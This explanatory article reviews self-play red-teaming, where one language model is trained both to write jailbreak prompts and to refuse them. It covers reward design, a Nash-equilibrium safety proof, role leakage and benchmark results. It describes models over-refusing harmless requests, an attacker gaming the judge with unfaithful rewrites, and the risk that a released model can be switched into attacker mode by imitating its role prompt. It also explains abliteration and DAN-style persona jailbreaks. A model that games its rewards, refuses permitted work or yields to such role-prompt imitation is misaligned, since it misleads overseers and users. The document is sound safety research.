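# One language model as both attacker and defender: what self-play red-teaming shows about keeping the two roles apart

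## What does it mean for one model to play both attacker and defender?

Self-play red-teaming is a method of safety training in which a language model writes prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, then answers them itself. A judge scores each exchange, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to improve at both tasks. The method grew out of red-teaming, a practice from security work in which people attack a system, with its developer's permission, to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. Attacks on a chatbot are usually just text. A tester rewords a forbidden request, presents it as fiction or approaches it indirectly, and notes whether the model complies. Researchers call a prompt that gets past a model's safety training a jailbreak.

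Researchers began to have language models write the attacks because human testers are expensive, according to *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's account of an automated red-teaming model. This made possible a cycle that *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) describes. Developers train one model, the attacker, to write prompts that make a second model, the defender, fail. They then use those prompts to train the defender to answer safely. They repeat this with a new attacker each time until the results settle.

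The problem with this cycle is that each side practises against an opponent that doesn't change. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* that the attacker learns techniques that the next patch makes obsolete, while the defender sees new ones only after someone has found them. A fixed collection of attacks is also limited in size, and a model can learn to resist the patterns in it without getting much better at resisting other attacks.

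Several groups have therefore moved to training both sides at once, so that each adapts to the other as it changes. Paulus and colleagues use two models with no parameters in common. Wallace and colleagues train one attacker against a varied set of separate defender models, and also call this self-play. Liu and colleagues use a single model for both roles, as do Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*. Liu and colleagues give two reasons for using one model. A second model would double the memory needed for training, or force the researchers to move parameters on and off the processors. An attacker that starts out identical to the defender should also expose the defender's own blind spots, whereas an outside attacker would teach it to resist the outsider's habits.

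### One round of play

A round in Self-RedTeam, the system Liu and colleagues built, begins with a seed, which is a plain request from the public WildJailbreak collection. Half of their 26,000 seeds are harmful. The other half are harmless but resemble harmful requests in form. For example, a request for a program that reads public files corresponds to a request for one that deletes government files.

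As attacker, the model receives a seed prompt and an instruction to rewrite it. The rewrite of a harmful seed should keep its intent but be harder to recognise as harmful, and the rewrite of a harmless seed should look suspicious but stay harmless. The model reasons privately, then writes the new prompt. As defender, the same model receives only the new prompt, as though a user had sent it, reasons privately again, and answers. The attacker rewrites only half of the seeds. The rest go to the defender unaltered, so it also practises on plain requests.

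A separate judge model then labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. These labels determine opposing rewards for the attacker and defender. A harmful answer raises the attacker's reward by exactly as much as it lowers the defender's. The attacker also gains when the defender refuses a harmless prompt. The harmless seeds are included because without them the defender could win every round by refusing everything.

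Safety Self-Play, the system of Wang and colleagues, uses a simpler round than Self-RedTeam. Every seed is a harmful goal, and the judge gives the answer one score, from 1 for a refusal or a safe redirection to 5 for full compliance. The attacker's and defender's rewards both come from that score. The score does not penalise needless refusals, so a separate test on harmless requests matters more for this system.

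Reinforcement learning uses the rewards to change the model, without showing it correct answers. A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) and samples from them, so one input can lead to many different texts. The algorithm subtracts a baseline from each text's reward to get the text's advantage. It then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine the probabilities, to make texts with a positive advantage more likely and texts with a negative advantage less likely. In one-model self-play, the algorithm uses both attacks and answers to adjust the same weights.

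### What tells the model which role it is in

The model uses the same weights to attack and defend, and only its input text differs. In Self-RedTeam, an instruction called the role prompt sets each role. The attacker's role prompt introduces the model as a red-teaming assistant working for developers and lists what counts as winning. The defender's describes an ordinary conversation in which an assistant thinks before answering, and doesn't mention a game or an opponent. Wang and colleagues write both roles as one function, applied to the harmful goal when the model attacks and to the resulting attack when it defends.

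That is a thin separation, though language models often rely on one like it. The same weights produce French for one request and computer code for another, and further training on code need not make the French worse. But those tasks don't compete, whereas the attacker and defender are rewarded for defeating each other. Paulus and colleagues doubt that the separation holds for attack and defence. They argue that sharing one set of parameters can entangle the two objectives, let updates for one role affect the other, and narrow the search for attacks, perhaps until the attacker declines to write any. In a footnote, they go further and claim that a model able to write harmful attacks under the right prompt will "necessarily be unsafe" as a defender.

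That last claim is true almost by definition if "unsafe" covers whatever a user could obtain by typing in the attacker's role prompt. If it covers only how the model answers ordinary harmful requests, the question is open, since a model might write attacks under one prompt and refuse reliably under every other. Paulus and colleagues use the footnote to argue for separate models but do not test the claim on its own.

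The defender is the product, so when one model plays both roles, anyone who receives the defender also receives the attacker. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend safeguards for release, including a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, placed before the conversation) that tells the model to refuse requests resembling the attacker's template, a classifier that monitors the text as the model produces it, and downloads only for people who accept terms of use. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI avoided the problem by keeping the attacker as a separate model and using only its attacks to train GPT-5.6. This took a training run about as large as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models, which few other groups could manage. The same choice between one model and two comes up wherever training rewards a model for defeating work it also produces,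 as when it writes both programs and the tests meant to break them.

### Counting failures and refusals

The usual measure of a defender is the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that elicit a harmful answer. A lower rate means a safer defender, but the rate also depends on how many tries the attacker gets. Wallace and colleagues count a scenario as a success if at least one attempt works, and Paulus and colleagues allow their trained attacker ten prompts per request when they test it. Liu and colleagues run most of their tests on fixed lists of prompts, with one answer per prompt. Rates from different papers are therefore seldom comparable, and it is more reliable to compare models that the same researchers tested in the same way.

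A model refuses when it declines a request. It can also avoid harm by steering the user to safe information on a related subject, which Paulus and colleagues reward their defender for doing. Over-refusal means declining harmless requests, such as a question about how to "kill" a process on a Linux computer. Researchers measure it with harmless prompts that look dangerous, and report either the share the model answers or the share it refuses. A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero, so that rate means little without a measure of over-refusal.

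The starting model also matters, because a model with ordinary safety training may decline to write attacks at all. Paulus and colleagues had this problem with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, so they used an abliterated copy as their attacker, meaning one whose weights had been edited to remove most of its refusals. For their controlled experiments, Wallace and colleagues started the attacker from a helpful-only model, which its developer trained to follow instructions but gave no safety training. Liu and colleagues started both roles from an abliterated Llama, which let them test whether self-play can build up refusals that are almost absent at the start.

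### Four outcomes and how to detect them

After one model has trained in both roles, it may be a less safe defender because it learned to attack. This is role leakage, in which behaviour that training rewarded in one role appears in the other, and it would raise the attack success rate. The model before training is a poor baseline, because the defensive half of the training lowers the rate and can hide a leak. A better baseline is a model from the same starting point that practised only defence, such as the one Liu and colleagues trained on a fixed set of prompts. Unlike that baseline, though, the self-play model both received the attacker's updates and practised on fresher attacks. Separating these two effects requires a third system, in which two models with separate weights play the same game under the same judge. It also helps to test harmful requests with no role prompt, since a leak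 might appear only outside the format in which the model learned to refuse.

Leakage can also run the other way, so that the attacker starts refusing because the model learned to defend. The direct way to measure this is to compare the share of rewriting requests that the attacker declines with the share that the same model declined before training. The attack success rate during training is a bad substitute because it drops both when the attacker refuses and when the defender improves. Testing successive versions of the attacker against one frozen defender removes this ambiguity. Wallace and colleagues did something similar when they tested saved versions of their attacker against earlier and later versions of the defender, but their attacker and defender did not share weights, so this kind of leakage could not occur.

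Practice in one role may instead help the other, a effect we can call useful transfer. A model that has disguised many requests might recognise disguised requests more easily as a defender. Researchers can test this by training a model in one role and measuring it in the other. For example, they can train it only as an attacker, then compare the success rate of attacks against it and its over-refusal rate with those of the starting model. A safer defender at the end of ordinary self-play does not establish transfer, because a separate attacker would also have supplied harder prompts to practise on, and the gain could come from those prompts rather than the shared weights.

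Finally, both skills may coexist, each tied to its role prompt. To show this, researchers have to test the same saved model in both roles. Under the attacker's prompt, they measure how often its attacks succeed against other models. As a defender, they measure how often attacks on it succeed and how often it refuses harmless requests. Wang and colleagues do the first part by testing their system's attacks on six models, including GPT-4o, and they test its defence separately. Good scores in both roles would not show how firmly each skill is tied to its prompt. To test that, researchers have to reword the attacker's instruction, leave it out, or place an imitation of it inside a user's message, and see which behaviour appears. If a loose imitation is enough to bring out the attacker, the model's good defence scores apply only to users who don't try one.

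These outcomes can also occur together. Self-play might make a model better at spotting disguised harmful requests but more willing to answer plain ones, and its average score over both kinds of prompt could match that of a model trained only on defence. Equal averages are therefore weak evidence that the roles stayed apart, unless the researchers report scores for each kind of prompt separately and change one feature of the training at a time.

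## How can one set of weights learn from two opposite rewards?

In Self-RedTeam, the attacker and defender have opposite rewards, and both rewards change the same weights. The changes don't cancel out, because the training algorithm uses each reward to adjust only how likely the model is to produce the text it wrote in that role. The roles can still interfere with each other, since both kinds of text depend on the same weights.

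### How Self-RedTeam scores a round

The attacker rewrites half of the harmful seeds and half of the harmless ones, which gives Liu and colleagues four equal groups of prompts. The model answers a prompt for every seed but writes attacks for only half of them, so attacks make up about a third of the texts it learns from. Writing the attacks makes training longer. A full run on Llama 3.1 8B took 2 hours 43 minutes, compared with 1 hour 51 minutes for a run that trained only the defender.

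Each role's reasoning is hidden from the other, so the defender can't read the attacker's plan for disguising a harmful request. The judge also ignores the reasoning, but the reward still affects it because the algorithm adjusts every token of an output. Training therefore changes how the model plans an attack as well as how it words one. The reasoning also seems to reduce over-refusal, since a version that Liu and colleagues trained without it refused far more harmless prompts.

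The judge is WildGuard, a classifier with 7 billion parameters. Two rewards follow from its three labels for each round. The harm reward gives the defender +h for a harmless answer and −h for a harmful one. The refusal reward gives it +f for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and −f for doing the opposite. The defender's total for each combination is:

| | Refusal | Harmless answer | Harmful answer |
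|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt labelled harmful | h + f | h − f | −h − f |
| Prompt labelled harmless | h − f | h + f | −h + f |

The attacker receives the same total with its sign reversed. Liu and colleagues leave h and f as symbols in their formulas, but their relative sizes matter. If both equal 1, refusing a harmful prompt scores 2, as does giving a harmless answer to a harmless prompt, while giving a harmful answer to a harmful prompt scores −2. A defender that responds to a harmful prompt by steering the user to safe information, without refusing, scores 0. A harmful answer to a prompt the judge has labelled harmless also scores 0, which is odd for a safety reward. Making h larger than f removes this tie.

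Two more rewards are separate from this exchange. Each role gains a fixed amount for correctly separating its reasoning from its answer and loses the same amount for failing to. The attacker also gains or loses a fixed amount depending on whether the judge gives its rewritten prompt the same label as the seed. Without this term, the attacker could turn a harmful seed into a harmless request that sounds alarming, since it is rewarded when the defender refuses something harmless. The term does not fully prevent this. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker alone against a fixed defender, the share of faithful rewrites fell to about half, and they think the attacker was using unfaithful ones to win more often.

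### From scores to a change in the weights

Self-RedTeam uses an algorithm called Re++, which needs no second network to predict rewards. The model produces one output for each input, and the algorithm turns the reward for that output into an advantage for each of its tokens:

advantage of token t = role's reward − β × (KL at token t + … + KL at the last token)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from those it had before training. The penalty discourages the model from drifting into strange text, and it is light because β is 0.01. It affects the two roles differently in the runs that start from an abliterated Llama, because that model hardly ever refuses before training. The penalty therefore slightly discourages the refusals that the defender is learning, and it helps keep the attacker from refusing to write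 attacks.

Next, the algorithm normalises the advantages separately for each role, subtracting that role's batch average and dividing by its standard deviation. A clipping rule limits the size of each step by removing the benefit of moving a token's probability further in the same direction once it has changed by more than a set proportion. Attacks and answers go into the same mini-batches, so both roles influence each update. The updates are small, with a learning rate that starts at 5 × 10⁻⁷ and then decreases, and Liu and colleagues stop after 200 steps.

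The game doesn't reward good conversation, and models trained on it alone became terse. Their average reply length fell from 2,333 to 582 on AlpacaEval, a test in which another model compares replies with those of a strong reference system. Liu and colleagues therefore add optional supervised fine-tuning, which directly raises the probability of example answers. The examples are the starting model's own replies to 30,000 harmless prompts, along with reasoning that the model wrote afterward to show how it might have reached each reply. The researchers removed the under 3% of examples that contained harmful content or wrong refusals. Each combined update trains the model on both the examples and the game. With the examples included, the average length recovered to 1,926.

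### Safety Self-Play's simpler rewards

Wang and colleagues need only the judge's score from 1 to 5. They convert it as follows:

attacker's reward = (score − 1) ÷ 4  
defender's reward = (5 − score) ÷ 4

A refusal (a score of 1) gives the attacker a reward of 0 and the defender a reward of 1. Full compliance reverses these rewards, and a score of 3 gives each role 0.5. The rewards always add up to 1, so one role gains what the other loses. A weight λ multiplies the attacker's reward and sets how much attack counts relative to defence. Wang and colleagues do not give the value of λ or name the reinforcement learning algorithm they use, so a reader can't tell how strongly their training pushes the model to attack.

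Wang and colleagues' main addition is a store of past failures. If the attacker's reward for a round falls below 0.5, the system keeps the harmful goal so the model can try another attack on it later. If the defender's reward falls below 0.5, the system keeps the attack. Since the rewards add up to 1, a score of 1 or 2 counts as a failed attack and a score of 4 or 5 as a failed defence, while a score of 3 counts as neither. The store therefore misses some failed defences, because they count a 3 as a successful attack when they test the finished model.

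To decide which failures to replay, the system computes a priority for each:

priority = (1 − latest reward) + √2 × √(ln N ÷ (n + 1))

N is the number of items in that role's store, and n is how many times the system has replayed this one. The first part favours hard cases and the second favours rarely replayed ones. The second part matters much more at the beginning. Each store levelled off at about 80 items, which makes the second part about 2.96 for an item the system has never replayed and 2.09 after one replay. The system removes an item once the model does well enough on it, and the judge gives whole-number scores, so an item still in the store has a latest reward of 0 or 0.25. The first part can therefore differ by only 0.25 between items, so the system works through the store evenly for the first few replays, with difficulty breaking ties.

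### Why the two rewards do not cancel

Let a be the attack the model writes in one round and d its answer. The model writes a after reading the attacker's role prompt and the seed, and writes d after reading the defender's role prompt and a. Call the probabilities of these texts P(a) and P(d). For each text there is a direction in which to change the weights that raises its log-probability fastest. Mathematicians call it the gradient and write it ∇log P. Reinforcement learning of this kind multiplies each text's gradient by the reward for that text and adds the results:

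update = (attacker's reward) × ∇log P(a) + (defender's reward) × ∇log P(d)

If the attacker wins and receives +2, the defender receives −2, and the update is 2 × (∇log P(a) − ∇log P(d)), where a is the attack and d is the defender's harmful answer. The opposite rewards apply to different texts, so the update makes the attack more probable when the model reads the attacker's instructions, and the harmful answer less probable when it reads the attack as a user's message. The update would be zero only if the two gradients were identical, meaning that every small change to the weights would change both log-probabilities equally. That is very unlikely for two different texts that follow different instructions.

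The two rewards would cancel if the algorithm added them together and applied the sum to the whole round. In Self-RedTeam's main game, the sum is always 0, so every update would be zero. In Safety Self-Play with λ equal to 1, the sum is always 1, so the model would get the same reward whatever it wrote. Individual updates would then move the weights randomly and average out to zero, because the probabilities of all possible texts must add up to 1 and no update can raise them all.

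The training objective that Wang and colleagues give adds λ times the attacker's reward to the defender's reward, and training looks for the weights that maximize the total. If the formula allows one choice of weights to improve both terms, the total for any round is 1 + (λ − 1) × the attacker's reward, because the two rewards sum to 1. With λ at 1, all weights are equally good. With λ below 1, the best model is the safest defender against the weakest possible attacks, and with λ above 1, it is a model that attacks and then complies. None of these is the contest that Wang and colleagues describe, in which each role improves its own reward while treating the other as fixed for that update. That happens when each reward multiplies only its own role's gradient.

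### Why each role gets its own baseline

Self-RedTeam normalises the advantages separately for each role, and an example with invented numbers shows why. The attacker wins three of four rounds, the winner of each round receives +2 and the loser −2, and there is no KL penalty. The attacker's rewards are then +2, +2, +2 and −2, and the defender's are −2, −2, −2 and +2.

If the algorithm pools all eight rewards, their average is 0 and their standard deviation is 2, so each win has an advantage of +1 and each loss −1. The average advantage is then +0.5 for the attacker's outputs and −0.5 for the defender's. If the algorithm normalises each role separately, both roles have an average advantage of zero. The attacker's average reward is +1 and its standard deviation is about 1.73, so each successful attack gets (2 − 1) ÷ 1.73, or +0.58, and the failed attack gets −1.73. The defender's average reward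 is −1, so its one success gets +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58.

| | Attacker wins | Attacker loses | Defender wins | Defender loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Separate | +0.58 | −1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 |

Pooling the two roles makes the attacker's texts more probable on balance and the defender's less probable, just because the attacker is ahead. Over unlimited rounds this bias would average out, as the effect of a constant reward does. But Liu and colleagues train on batches of 32 on each of four processors, so in any one batch the bias adds noise to the updates of the shared weights. The noise is worse for the losing role, because making a text less probable shifts probability to other texts without specifying which. A defender that mostly receives negative advantages therefore learns what to avoid but little about what to do. Separate normalisation gives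 the rare safe answer three times the weight of each unsafe one, which helps early in training, when the defender is losing.

Liu and colleagues say that separate normalisation was "particularly important" for good performance, but their main comparisons do not include a run without it, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Researchers who train one model on two-player games use role-specific baselines for the same reason. Self-RedTeam's baseline is still crude because it averages over all of a role's outputs in the batch, so a defender gets the same advantage for answering a plain harmless question as for seeing through a skilful disguise. Separate normalisation also removes any difference in scale between the roles' rewards, so if Safety Self-Play normalised this way, multiplying the attacker's reward by λ beforehand would have no effect.

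### How the roles can still interfere

Each role's gradient covers all the weights, so an update that makes an attack more probable also changes how the model answers as defender. Training in one role can help or hurt the other, depending on how the two gradients line up. The roles learn independently only if the gradients don't overlap.

In a toy model with two adjustable numbers, a and b, the tendency to go along with harmful requests is a + b × z, where z is +1 under the attacker's role prompt and −1 under the defender's. The number a is the general tendency, and b is the part that depends on the role. The logistic function turns the result into a probability, with 0 meaning 50%. Training pushes the attacker's tendency up with strength p, because rewriting a harmful request well means going along with it, and pushes the defender's tendency down with strength q. As a result, a changes in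 proportion to p − q, and b in proportion to p + q.

So the opposing pressures cancel in the general tendency, a, and reinforce each other in the part that depends on the role, b. If a and b start at 0, and both pressures equal 1 for ten steps of size 0.1, then a stays at 0 and b reaches 2. The opposite rewards have taught the model to tell the roles apart, and it now goes along with harmful requests 88% of the time as attacker and 12% as defender.

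If the defender's pressure is halved, then after the same ten steps a is 0.5 and b is 1.5. The attacker's rate is still 88%, but the defender's is 27%. For a prompt that resembles neither role's instructions, with z at 0, the rate is 62%, up from 50% at the start. This is role leakage from attack into defence, caused by the imbalance between the two pressures. If the defender's pressure were the stronger one, a would fall and the attacker would become less likely to write attacks. A real model has billions of weights and many features that distinguish one prompt from another, so the toy can't predict the size of either effect, but it shows why testing only under the defender's role prompt could miss a leak.

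### A proof that the defender is safe at equilibrium

Liu and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect this process to produce a safe defender. In their simplified game, the attacker sends a prompt, the defender replies, and a judge scores the exchange between −1 and 1. The defender wants a high score and the attacker a low one. An unsafe reply scores −1 and a safe reply scores 0 or more. The key assumption is that a plain refusal counts as safe but unhelpful and scores 0. They prove (Theorem 1) that if the two players are at a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only its own strategy, the defender's reply to every possible prompt is safe.

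The proof is by contradiction and takes two steps:

1. The defender could always switch to refusing everything, which would score 0 against any attacker. At an equilibrium no switch helps, so the defender's average score must already be at least 0.
2. Suppose there were some prompt that drew an unsafe reply. The attacker could switch to sending that prompt every time, and the average score would be −1. At an equilibrium this switch can't help the attacker either, so the average score must already be −1 or lower. That contradicts step 1, so no such prompt exists.

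The result is attractive because it covers prompts that the attacker never sends, an assurance that no finite list of test attacks could give. However, "safe" here means safe according to the judge, so a mistake that the judge makes consistently would survive at equilibrium.

The reasoning also assumes that the defender gives one fixed reply to each prompt, but a language model normally samples its replies. With sampling, the second step limits only the average score for each prompt. Suppose the attacker sends only prompts for which a refusal is the best safe reply, so the average score is 0. For some other prompt, the defender might give an unsafe reply 20% of the time and a helpful, safe reply worth 0.5 the rest of the time. That prompt averages 0.2, so the attacker gains nothing by switching to it, and the defender gains nothing by improving on a prompt it never sees. This is an equilibrium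 even though one in five replies to that prompt is unsafe. Liu and colleagues sample replies during training but run their safety tests without sampling, which is closer to the defender in the theorem.

With the same attacker, an equilibrium defender can be useless. If the attacker sends only prompts for which no response scores higher than a refusal, a defender that refuses everything can't improve, and the attacker can't do better against it. The proof allows this outcome, but Self-RedTeam discourages it by supplying harmless seed prompts and penalising needless refusals, neither of which is part of the simplified game.

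Those changes affect the assumption about refusals. In the rewards Self-RedTeam actually uses, refusing everything scores at least h − f, and a harmful answer scores at most −h + f. The argument holds only if the first number is greater, which requires h > f. If h and f are equal, a harmful answer to a prompt the judge has labelled harmless scores the same as a refusal, and step 2 no longer contradicts step 1.

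### What shared weights do to the proof

Both steps of the proof change one player and keep the other fixed, which is straightforward when the players are separate models. When they share weights, switching the defender to "refuse everything" requires weights that make the model refuse everything as defender while writing exactly the same attacks as before. Such weights exist only if the role prompt can separate the two behaviours completely.

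In the toy model, training stops moving b only when p + q is zero and stops moving a only when p equals q. Both conditions hold only when p and q are zero, so neither role can gain by changing, as equilibrium requires. Without b, the model can't respond to its role, and training can stop wherever p equals q. There the attacker would still benefit from becoming more willing and the defender from becoming less willing, but the single number they share can't move in both directions. The players are therefore not at a Nash equilibrium, and the theorem doesn't apply.

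Large language models are much closer to having b than to lacking it, because they already behave differently under different instructions. Some setting of the weights could therefore plausibly let one model play each role as well as a separate model could, but 200 small updates may not find it. Liu and colleagues report that their attacker sometimes refused to write harmful attacks and attribute this to the shared parameters, so the roles were not fully separated in at least some of their runs. The theorem therefore supports self-play between an attacker and a defender in general, but gives no particular reason to use one model for both.

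### Reward shaping and the authors' reply

Another difficulty is that the full rewards in Self-RedTeam are not zero-sum. Both roles can earn the formatting reward in the same round, and only the attacker can earn the one for faithful rewriting. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues argue that these terms are better understood as limits on each player's strategies. Both players must follow the format, the attacker must remain able to write harmless prompts, and the defender must not refuse harmless requests. Within those limits the players still compete for the original safety reward, which is zero-sum, so Liu and colleagues claim that the theorem holds unchanged.

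Training can't enforce such limits exactly, so it penalizes breaking them. Liu and colleagues point out that as the penalty weight grows, the game approaches the one with strict limits, and that the error is bounded for a large enough finite weight. This is a standard result about penalty methods, and it doesn't establish that the penalty weights they used are large enough.

The claim that the theorem carries over unchanged also has a gap. The proof depends on the defender being able to switch to refusing everything, but the new rules don't allow it to refuse harmless requests. We can repair the proof by having the defender switch instead to refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones safely. This repair assumes that the defender can tell the two kinds of prompt apart in every case, including the ones the attacker designed to confuse it, which is a much stronger assumption than being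 able to refuse everything.

Paulus and colleagues instead use a game that is not zero-sum. Their two models receive rewards based on preferences between outputs, and one model's gain need not equal the other's loss. They give up the simple proof, but no longer have to justify the parts of the reward that don't fit it.

### Does training reach an equilibrium?

Liu and colleagues state that Theorem 1 describes an equilibrium but does not guarantee that training will reach it. *GARIP*, a paper on self-play in two-player zero-sum games, notes in its abstract a problem well known in game theory, that with simple gradient methods the players' latest strategies circle the equilibrium instead of settling on it.

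In the smallest example, each player controls one number. The attacker chooses x and receives a reward of x × y, and the defender chooses y and receives −x × y. The equilibrium is at x = 0 and y = 0. If each player repeatedly takes a small step of size s to improve its own reward, x changes by s × y and y changes by −s × x. Each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + s², so the players circle the equilibrium and drift slowly away from it, however small the steps are.

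When Safety Self-Play is trained without its store of past failures, the attacker's and defender's reward curves are mirror images, because the two rewards add up to 1, and they swing around 0.5 with no overall trend. Wang and colleagues think the model keeps adapting to its latest opponent and forgetting how to handle earlier ones. With the store added, both curves rise. In the contest itself, any gain for one role is a loss for the other, but the replayed attacks and defences come from different rounds, whose rewards need not add up to 1. The rise is therefore good evidence that the model overcomes its old failures, but not much evidence about whether the players are approaching an equilibrium.

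A common remedy for circling is to penalise each player for moving away from a reference strategy. *GARIP* points out that a fixed reference leads only to the equilibrium of the penalised game. Self-RedTeam's KL penalty uses a fixed reference, the starting model, so even a run that converged would not reach the theorem's equilibrium, though the difference may be small because the penalty's weight is 0.01.

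Liu and colleagues cite the defender's rate of harmless answers, which settles near 100% during self-play, as evidence that training gets close enough to an equilibrium. But a model that they trained only to defend, against a fixed set of prompts, also reached a nearly perfect rate in training, and it still did worse than the self-play model on most of the later tests of disguised harmful prompts. A high rate shows that the defender beats the attacks it currently faces, but an equilibrium also requires that no other attacker could do better. A more direct test would be to freeze the finished defender and train a new attacker against it for as long as the attacker keeps improving.

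## Does learning to attack make the same model a less safe responder?

Models trained in both roles with Self-RedTeam gave harmful answers less often than before training, and on most tests less often than models that Liu and colleagues trained only to defend. If practising attacks made the defender less safe, the rest of self-play outweighed that effect. The effect can't be ruled out, because neither Liu and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues show how a model trained only to attack behaves as a defender.

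### Self-play compared with defence-only training

Liu and colleagues ran Self-RedTeam on Llama 3.1 8B, its abliterated copy, and Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. WildGuard was the judge, and the main training settings worked for both Llama and Qwen without adjustment. They also trained a defence-only version of each starting model on prompts collected in advance. They trained both the self-play and defence-only versions with and without supervised fine-tuning on ordinary chat.

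The hardest test uses the adversarial harmful prompts in WildJailbreak, which disguise a harmful request with tactics that the dataset's creators found in real conversations between users and chatbots. The abliterated Llama gave harmful answers to 99.1% of them before training and 24.0% after self-play with fine-tuning. The rate fell from 67.5% to 21.4% for the ordinary Llama and from 74.2% to 37.2% for the largest Qwen. After defence-only training with the same fine-tuning, the three models' rates were 43.2%, 25.9% and 50.5%, respectively.

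An earlier version of the paper reports this test for all five models. Its rates differ a little from the published ones (41.9% instead of 37.2% for the largest Qwen after self-play and fine-tuning, and 19.2% instead of 21.4% for the ordinary Llama), but self-play comes out ahead in both. The earlier version gives these attack success rates, in percent:

| Starting model | Before training | Defence only | Self-play | Defence only + fine-tuning | Self-play + fine-tuning |
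|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 86.6 | 69.4 | 50.9 | 64.3 | 55.4 |
| Qwen 7B | 86.4 | 51.6 | 33.4 | 56.8 | 48.4 |
| Qwen 14B | 74.2 | 56.4 | 24.7 | 54.7 | 41.9 |
| Llama 8B | 67.5 | 35.2 | 14.4 | 26.3 | 19.2 |
| Abliterated Llama 8B | 99.1 | 69.5 | 53.6 | 43.2 | 24.0 |

Self-play has the lower rate in all ten comparisons. Fine-tuning shrinks its lead on the four ordinary models and makes their self-play versions less safe. This may be because the fine-tuning examples are the starting model's own replies, which pull the model back towards its old behaviour. If that were the whole explanation, the abliterated Llama should have become less safe too, but its rate fell by more than half when Liu and colleagues added fine-tuning.

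The abstract of the earlier version reports that self-play gives a 65.5% improvement on this test over defenders trained against static attackers. That figure matches the fall from 69.5% to 24.0% for the abliterated Llama, but in that comparison the self-play training included fine-tuning and the defence-only training did not. The improvement is 44% when both include fine-tuning and 23% when neither does.

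Results also vary between runs. The abliterated Llama's 24.0% is an average over eight trained checkpoints, which Liu and colleagues report with a range of ±8.1 points. Its 19-point lead over defence-only training is well outside that range. The ordinary Llama's lead is only 4.5 points in the published version, and if its runs vary as much, one run of each kind couldn't establish a lead that small.

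### Where self-play is no better

Self-play's advantage is less consistent on other collections of attacks, such as DAN, a set of jailbreaks that tell the model to adopt a persona with no rules, and the adversarial part of HarmBench. Liu and colleagues assembled the latter from 1,500 existing attacks, written with 15 methods against 22 other models. With fine-tuning on both sides, the 7B Qwen failed on 21.7% of DAN prompts after self-play and 19.0% after defence-only training. On HarmBench's attacks, the rates were 16.5% and 15.5%. The ordinary Llama was also about a percentage point worse after self-play on both tests, while the other three models were 1 to 6 points better on both.

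One possible reason is that WildJailbreak is closer to the training game than HarmBench is. The game's seeds come from the plain part of the WildJailbreak dataset, and the dataset's adversarial prompts are fluent rewrites of harmful requests, which is also what the attacker learns to write. Some of HarmBench's methods instead search for odd strings of characters that make a model comply, which an attacker that writes natural sentences would rarely produce. If so, the large gains on WildJailbreak partly reflect practice on similar material, though the defence-only models also trained on data from WildJailbreak.

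Plain harmful requests are more informative about role leakage than disguised ones, and Liu and colleagues report the two separately. The ordinary Llama without fine-tuning did better on disguised prompts after self-play than after defence-only training, but worse on plain ones. On disguised prompts in WildGuardTest, a test set released with the WildGuard judge, it gave harmful answers to 10.1% after defence-only training and 3.0% after self-play. On plain prompts in the same set, the rates were 0.5% and 1.7%. On HarmBench's 321 plain requests, they were 5.6% (18 prompts) and 7.8% (25 prompts).

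A difference of seven prompts is weak evidence for a leak. When both versions had fine-tuning, the difference shrank to about two prompts on HarmBench and disappeared on WildGuardTest. Self-play also did at least as well as defence-only training on the plain requests in both sets for all three Qwen models and the abliterated Llama. An effect that appears in one of five models, and only without fine-tuning, could easily be noise. The best test for a real leak would be more prompts and more runs on the ordinary Llama without fine-tuning.

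The abliterated Llama with fine-tuning has a different weakness, which is that self-play made it refuse fewer harmful prompts. Its self-play version refused 81.4% of the 200 harmful prompts in XSTest, which pairs similar-looking safe and unsafe questions, while the defence-only version refused 87.1%. On 600 toxic prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark for over-refusal, the figures were 84.6% and 87.3%. Both tests count a harmless answer as a failure if it doesn't refuse. On tests that count harmful answers to plain requests, the self-play version did slightly better than the defence-only one. It may therefore have given more safe answers without refusing, although the two kinds of test use different prompts.

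Self-play rebuilt refusals that abliteration had removed. The abliterated Llama refused 1.4% of the OR-Bench prompts before training. After self-play and fine-tuning, it refused about as many as the ordinary Llama with Meta's safety training, which refused 85.6%.

### How often the defender refuses harmless requests

The hardest check on over-refusal is the other adversarial part of WildJailbreak, which contains harmless prompts written to resemble jailbreaks. The earlier version of the paper gives these shares of such prompts answered, in percent:

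| Starting model | Before training | Defence only + fine-tuning | Self-play + fine-tuning | Self-play without hidden reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 99.2 | 98.8 | 96.0 | 92.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 99.2 | 99.2 | 97.6 | 95.6 |
| Qwen 14B | 99.2 | 98.8 | 98.0 | 96.0 |
| Llama 8B | 98.4 | 93.2 | 90.8 | 45.2 |
| Abliterated Llama 8B | 99.2 | 89.4 | 80.6 | 47.0 |

Without hidden reasoning, both Llama models refused more than half of the harmless prompts. Disguised harmful prompts succeeded only 0.9% of the time against the ordinary Llama and 6.2% against the abliterated one, but much of that safety came from refusing anything that looked like a jailbreak. The Qwen models hardly had this problem, so hidden reasoning matters much more for the Llama models.

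With reasoning, self-play versions answered fewer disguised harmless prompts than defence-only versions in all five models, both with and without fine-tuning. The gap was smaller than without reasoning, and the largest was 12 points, for the ordinary Llama without fine-tuning. Some of self-play's lead on harmful prompts therefore comes from refusing more disguised prompts in general, whether or not they are harmful.

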